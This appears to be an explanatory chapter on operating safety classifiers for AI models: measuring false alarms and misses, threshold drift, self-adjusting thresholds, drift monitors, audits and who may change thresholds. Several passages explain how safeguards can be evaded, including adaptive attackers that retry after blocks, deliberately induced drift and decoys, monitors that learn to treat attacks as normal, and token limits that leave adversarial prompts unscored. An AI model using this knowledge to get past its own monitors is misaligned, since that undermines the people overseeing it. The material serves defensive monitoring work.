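- On a fixed set of harmful requests, Fable 5.1's classifiers caught everything. The test was therefore too easy to show how much stronger they might be than other classifiers that score near the top.
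- On sessions that an AI grader had judged purely defensive, Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5, though more than Opus 5.
- An automated attacker had 400 calls to complete each hacking task. It could see when the safeguards blocked it and go back to try something else. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

A better classifier would produce this pattern of fewer false alarms and similar robustness against an adaptive attacker. Some of the reduction may instead come from the new rules, since Anthropic says its revised policy helped reduce blocks on defensive work. But this is stronger evidence than the 85% figure, because Anthropic measured both false alarms and missed adversarial inputs.

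Fable 5.2 followed in November. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic's early testing across three products recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If those two subjects account for nearly all blocks, these figures imply that about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity.

As of December 2026, Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing (authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses), exploit generation and most biology research. Opus 4.8 answers the blocked cybersecurity requests, and Opus 5 answers the blocked biology requests. Organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's two recently expanded verification programmes. The newer Opus 5.5 has its own safeguards, which Anthropic switched off to measure how well the model finds vulnerabilities.

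An 85% cut in biology fallbacks followed by a 40% cut would leave about 9% of the number at launch, if both applied to the same traffic. This is only a rough guide, because Anthropic measured the cuts on different versions and at different times. The cuts also can't be converted into a new share of sessions to compare with the original 5%, because one session can contain several blocks. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's, but Help Net Security gives no miss rate to support this.

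## Keeping the threshold right after deployment

Anthropic changed Fable's safeguards deliberately, but an operating point can also move while the threshold stays the same, because harmless traffic and attacks both change after launch. Retraining the classifier can shift both the false alarm rate and the detection rate, because the new version scores the same inputs differently.

### What moves an operating point

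Suppose harmless requests to a service set off the alarm 0.1% of the time. A publisher of crime novels then becomes a customer. Its requests make up a tenth of the total, and 5% of them set off the alarm even though they are harmless. The overall false alarm rate rises to about 0.6%, six times what the operator planned for.

Attacks change too. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a jailbreak detector on one month of prompts from 2023 and tested it on later prompts. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months.

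Retraining the detector every week on labels it had assigned itself cut the miss rate from 4% to 0.3% at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. This worked because the jailbreaks changed gradually. If a completely new kind of attack gets past the detector, it is labeled harmless, and the detector is then retrained on that wrong label.

The software around a classifier can also fail. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) used reasoning models as monitors. With output limited to 16 tokens, three models gave no valid score for any of 100 prompts because their hidden reasoning used up the tokens. The software recorded a default score instead.

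One of the models, o3, needed 46 tokens to score half of the harmless prompts but 117 to score half of the adversarial ones. An operator who tested an 80-token limit only on harmless prompts could easily overlook that o3 would return an empty answer for more than half of the adversarial prompts. An empty answer should count as a failure of the monitor, not as a harmless score.

### Keeping the meaning of a score through retraining

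Suppose 0.1% of harmless inputs score above 0.62 on the current version of a classifier, and 0.4% do on the next. Any customer who blocks at 0.62 will get four times as many false alarms after the update. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, describes how Cisco's AI security team avoids this. The method applies the quantile calibration described earlier to the whole range of scores:

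1. Run the new version on a large sample of harmless inputs and sort the raw scores.
2. For each raw score, estimate the share of harmless inputs that score at least as high.
3. Convert that share into a published score using a fixed scale, on which 0.5 always means a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

Customers see only the published score, so those who block at 0.5 can keep that setting after every update. To test the method, Berlin fitted the scale to 59,706 legitimate credit card transactions and checked it on another 139,315.

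| Published score | Intended false alarm rate | Measured false alarm rate | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 10.053% | 0.5% |
| 0.3 | 1% | 1.023% | 2.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.1005% | 0.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.01% | 0.0093% | 7.2% |

The small error at 0.1% is partly luck, since only about 60 of the transactions used to fit the scale lay above that threshold. Berlin's planning rule requires about 64,000 harmless inputs to get within 25% of a 0.1% target, and 640,000 for a 0.01% target. The measured rate at 0.01% is based on only 13 false alarms, so the true rate could be from 0.005% to 0.016%.

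Berlin tested one version of one model, so the results don't directly show stability across updates. Refitting the scale for each version should provide that stability, as long as the harmless sample still resembles live traffic. But refitting doesn't keep the detection rate constant. This model caught 83% of fraud at a published score of 0.5, and a worse one could catch 40% at the same score, so the operator has to measure detection again after every update.

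### Thresholds that adjust themselves

Some systems recalibrate continuously by moving the threshold after every input:

new threshold = old threshold + η × (e − α)

Here *e* is 1 if the input set off the alarm and 0 if it didn't, α is the target alarm rate, and η (eta) sets the step size. With α = 10% and η = 0.05, each alarm raises the threshold by 0.045, and each input without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. One alarm and nine inputs without one therefore leave the threshold where it started.

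Suppose harmless scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and their average starts to rise by 0.0005 per input, or 0.05 per 100 inputs. The threshold rises by 0.045 after each alarm and falls by 0.005 after each input that doesn't set off the alarm. It therefore keeps up with the average if 11 of every 100 inputs set off the alarm instead of ten, since 11 × 0.045 − 89 × 0.005 = 0.05.

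| Inputs since the drift began | Rise in harmless scores | Average threshold | Alarm rate | Alarm rate with a fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.28 | 10% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 1.73 | 11% | 22% |
| 2,000 | 1.0 | 2.23 | 11% | 39% |
| 4,000 | 2.0 | 3.23 | 11% | 76% |

The rule has prevented many false alarms. But an attack with a score of 3, which would have set off the alarm at the start, gets through after 4,000 inputs. The alarm rate has barely changed, so it gives little warning of this. An attacker could also cause the drift deliberately, using decoys like those described earlier.

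Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, proved that a steady drift of *c* per input produces a long-run alarm rate of α + c/η, however far the scores have already moved. In the example, the rate is 10% + 0.0005/0.05 = 11%, and Atarmla's simulations matched it. The formula holds until the drift reaches η(1 − α) per input, which is 0.045 here. At that point the threshold can no longer keep up with the scores, and nearly every input sets off the alarm.

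A sudden jump in the scores produces about jump/η extra alarms in total, and then the alarm rate returns to its target. With η = 0.05, a jump of 2 would cause about 40 extra alarms, even if the scores stayed high forever.

Even a better detector can't always tell an attack from harmless drift. Suppose it must tolerate harmless drift of up to *v* per input in either direction. If harmless scores fall by *v* while an attack pushes them up by 2*v*, the result looks exactly like a harmless rise of *v*. Atarmla proved that in such cases no detector can catch the attack more often than it raises false alarms.

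The operator can still learn a lot by watching the threshold, which went from 1.28 to 3.23 in the example while the alarm rate moved by one point. She can set limits that the threshold can't cross until someone has looked into the cause.

The alarm rate can also reveal small drifts, because the rule makes it vary less than it would if alarms were independent. Over 800 inputs, its standard deviation is 0.4 percentage points instead of 1.06. In Atarmla's simulations, a check based on the smaller figure caught every drift that added 1.2 points to the alarm rate, while a check based on the larger figure caught none.

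### Monitors that look for drift

A drift monitor checks whether traffic as a whole has changed. Leong tested one that compares the latest 100 or 200 classifier scores with a sample of scores from before deployment. The monitor raises an alarm when the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions exceeds a limit.

In 800 runs with four safety classifiers, Leong followed 500 harmless prompts with 300 mostly harmful ones. The monitor raised an alarm in every run, though sometimes before the prompts changed. With the shorter window, valid detections took about 40 prompts on average.

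The monitor raised an alarm on 2.0% to 9.5% of 500-prompt streams with no drift, depending on the classifier. A service with a million requests a day handles 2,000 streams of that length, so at those rates it would get 40 to 190 false drift alarms a day.

When Leong added code, creative writing and longer conversations to harmless traffic made up of ordinary questions, one classifier's rate of false drift alarms rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the drift limit on this mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%.

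The monitor is poor at detecting small changes. In a simulation, a fifth of the traffic had to change before the monitor detected the shift at least 80% of the time. A method that adds up small deviations needed only 4% of the traffic to change and took about 930 prompts to detect the shift, but 4% is still far more than the share of attacks most operators would expect.

Attacks that lower the classifier's score are also hard for a monitor to detect, because they look like ordinary harmless traffic. Leong repeatedly streamed 22 attacks that had fooled one classifier, in different orders. The monitor watching that classifier missed the change in 38 of 40 runs.

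In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) monitor something closer to accuracy, using small models that estimate from the classifier's internal activity whether each of its decisions is wrong under the operator's policy. They gradually added harmful material of ten kinds to the traffic. The monitor detected all ten in every run, typically when the new material had reached 11.5% of traffic.

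It also raised an alarm in 14 of 90 runs without drift. A monitor that used only the classifier's scores raised none in those runs and was only slightly slower, typically detecting the new material at 13.4% of traffic.

Sandoval and Topcu then ran several campaigns in a row. After each successful repair, they added the latest harmful content to the monitor's baseline for normal traffic. Like the self-adjusting threshold, the monitor came to treat attacks as normal, and two late campaigns, involving fraud and material harm, raised no alarm.

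Leong also tested weighted conformal prediction, which automatically recomputes the threshold after a drift alarm, giving more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new traffic. The system can output "harmless", "harmful" or both, and is designed to include the correct label for 90% of inputs.

When harmful prompts were paraphrased, one classifier's share fell from 91% to 39.5%, and the repair raised it to 78.5%. Llama Guard 3's share fell from 89% to 17.5%, and the repair raised it only to 19%. The repair failed this way for three of the four classifiers. The model that compared old and new traffic separated the two perfectly, so it gave every calibration example the same minimum weight and the threshold hardly moved.

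First compressing the classifier's internal activity to 32 numbers helped with one type of drift, raising Llama Guard 3's share from 55.5% to 88.5%. But all the calibration examples were harmless and all the new ones were harmful, so these figures may not apply to ordinary changes in traffic.

### Why live data hides the miss rate

Staff usually review only flagged inputs, so they can't tell what share of attacks the system catches. Suppose a system flags 1,000 of a million daily requests, and reviewers find nine attacks among them. The detection rate is 90% if one other attack got through, but only 0.9% if 991 did.

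*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) uses this argument to prove that labels on selected items alone can't usefully limit how much the selection could have missed, so somebody has to examine unflagged inputs too.

**Random audits.** If the operator checks 3,000 random unflagged requests and finds no attacks, the classifier could still be missing nearly 1,000 attacks a day, by the same arithmetic as for false alarms. To show that it missed fewer than ten, the operator would have to check about 259,000 requests. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari proved that without further assumptions, no method of choosing which requests to check can greatly reduce this number.

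Checking suspicious inputs more often can help. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this to estimate how often users see content that breaks its rules. Each day, Pinterest samples content with many views and high risk scores more heavily, then corrects the estimate for each item's chance of selection.

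Suppose the operator checks one in ten of the 10,000 most suspicious unflagged requests and one in 1,000 of the rest. To estimate the total number of missed attacks, she counts each attack she finds in the first group as ten and each one in the second as 1,000. The estimate is right on average, but finding a single attack in the second group raises it by 1,000. That group includes the attacks that the classifier confidently rates as harmless.

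Mistakes by reviewers usually make the miss rate look too high. If 0.1% of items are violations and reviewers wrongly label 0.1% of harmless items as violations, about half the violations they report are mistakes. With rarer attacks, nearly all of them could be. Dobi and colleagues correct for this with the formula:

true share = (measured share − reviewers' false alarm rate) / (reviewers' detection rate − reviewers' false alarm rate)

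If reviewers catch 90% of violations and wrongly flag about 0.1% of harmless items, a measured share of 0.19% means a true share of about 0.1%. When the measured share suddenly rises, Pinterest has experts check the items that affect it most before accepting the change as real.

The operator should also set the audit's target for misses as a share of attacks. As *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) points out, a limit on errors as a share of all decisions is easy to meet when errors are rare. If one request in 100,000 is an attack, a system can miss every attack and its misses will still be only 0.001% of its decisions.

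The operator can send known attacks through the live system and count how many it catches. Airports do this by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger note that some of these images look artificial. A screener might spot the editing instead of the weapon, which would make the detection rate look too high.

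Planted prompts can have the same fault if they all come from one account or closely resemble the training data. They also measure detection only for attacks the operator already knows about. The operator should remove the planted prompts from the logs before using them for calibration.

Appeals can reveal false alarms but not misses, because attackers don't appeal when their inputs get through. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. About 10.6% of appeals succeeded, but the number of overturned bans was only 0.4% of the number of bans.

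The true share of mistaken bans could be higher than 0.4%, because many people never appeal, and lower than 10.6%, because people with a good case are probably more likely to appeal. Bans can also result from breaches unrelated to a classifier, such as using the service from an unsupported country.

### When to move a threshold and who may do it

A threshold should move only when the evidence goes beyond ordinary variation. With a budget of 0.1% and a million harmless requests a day, the operator expects 1,000 false alarms, and chance alone would usually keep the number between about 940 and 1,060. Real traffic varies more because the same users cause many alarms, so she should compare each day with previous ones. When the evidence does justify a change, a sensible order is:

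1. Look for a cause that a new threshold wouldn't fix, such as a software fault or a few accounts sending decoys.
2. Calculate the new threshold from recent harmless traffic, after checking the highest scores for attacks.
3. Measure detection on attacks that played no part in choosing the threshold.
4. Run the new setting beside the old one, logging what it would flag without acting on it.
5. Switch over, keep the old setting available and fix a date for the next review.

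The log-only trial takes little review time because reviewers need to examine only the inputs on which the two settings disagree. Suppose the old threshold flags 1,000 requests a day and a looser one would flag 600. If reviewers find two attacks among the 400 requests that would get through, the looser threshold would spare 398 harmless requests a day and let in two attacks. The change is worthwhile only if a miss is less than 199 times as bad as a false alarm.

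Users and attackers don't experience the new setting during the trial, so the trial can't show how they would react. The operator should therefore switch a small share of traffic to the new threshold first and watch for repeated attempts that score just below it.

She should also decide what counts as an acceptable result before seeing it. Sandoval and Topcu accepted a repair if the detection rate was no more than five percentage points below its level before the drift and the false alarm rate no more than five points above. Allowing five more points of false alarms would be far too generous for a service with a false alarm budget of 0.1%. Their test used only 300 labelled examples, so the measured detection rate could easily be several points off. Only 44 of the 79 accepted repairs improved detection.

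The operator should also test each update against the same fixed standard. If each update is compared only with the previous version, five updates that each lower the detection rate by four points could all pass, leaving the rate 20 points lower.

More people can be allowed to tighten a threshold than to loosen it. Users soon complain if a threshold is too strict, while a missed attack may go unnoticed for months. Staff on duty could be allowed to tighten it during an attack, with the change expiring after a day unless someone renews it. Loosening should need approval from a second person who has seen the detection results and isn't responsible for the number of complaints. Where false alarms can injure people, as in a car or a hospital, tightening needs the same approval.

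### The written record

Someone who wasn't involved should be able to check the choice from a single page. An entry for an imaginary prompt classifier might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date and people | Set 1 December 2026; names of the proposer and approver; next review 1 March 2027 |
| Detector and threshold | Version 3.2; blocks requests with a suspicion score above 0.83 |
| False alarm budget | 0.1% of harmless requests, about 1,000 a day |
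| Calibration data | 64,000 requests from different users, 1 to 14 November; 200 highest scores checked by hand |
| Realised false alarm rate | 33 in 30,000 new harmless requests, or 0.11% (95% interval 0.08% to 0.15%) |
| Detection by attack family | Role-play 470 of 500; translation 310 of 500; human testers who knew the detector 90 of 200 |
| Costs and base rate assumed | A miss is as bad as 10,000 false alarms; one request in 100,000 is an attack |
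| Audit of unflagged requests | No attacks in 3,000 random requests |

A reviewer can see from this entry that the false alarm rate is consistent with the budget and that translated attacks often get through. She can also test the assumptions. The stated costs and base rate require a likelihood ratio of about 10 at the threshold. If she thinks only one request in a million is an attack, the required ratio is about 100, and the current threshold probably flags too many requests.
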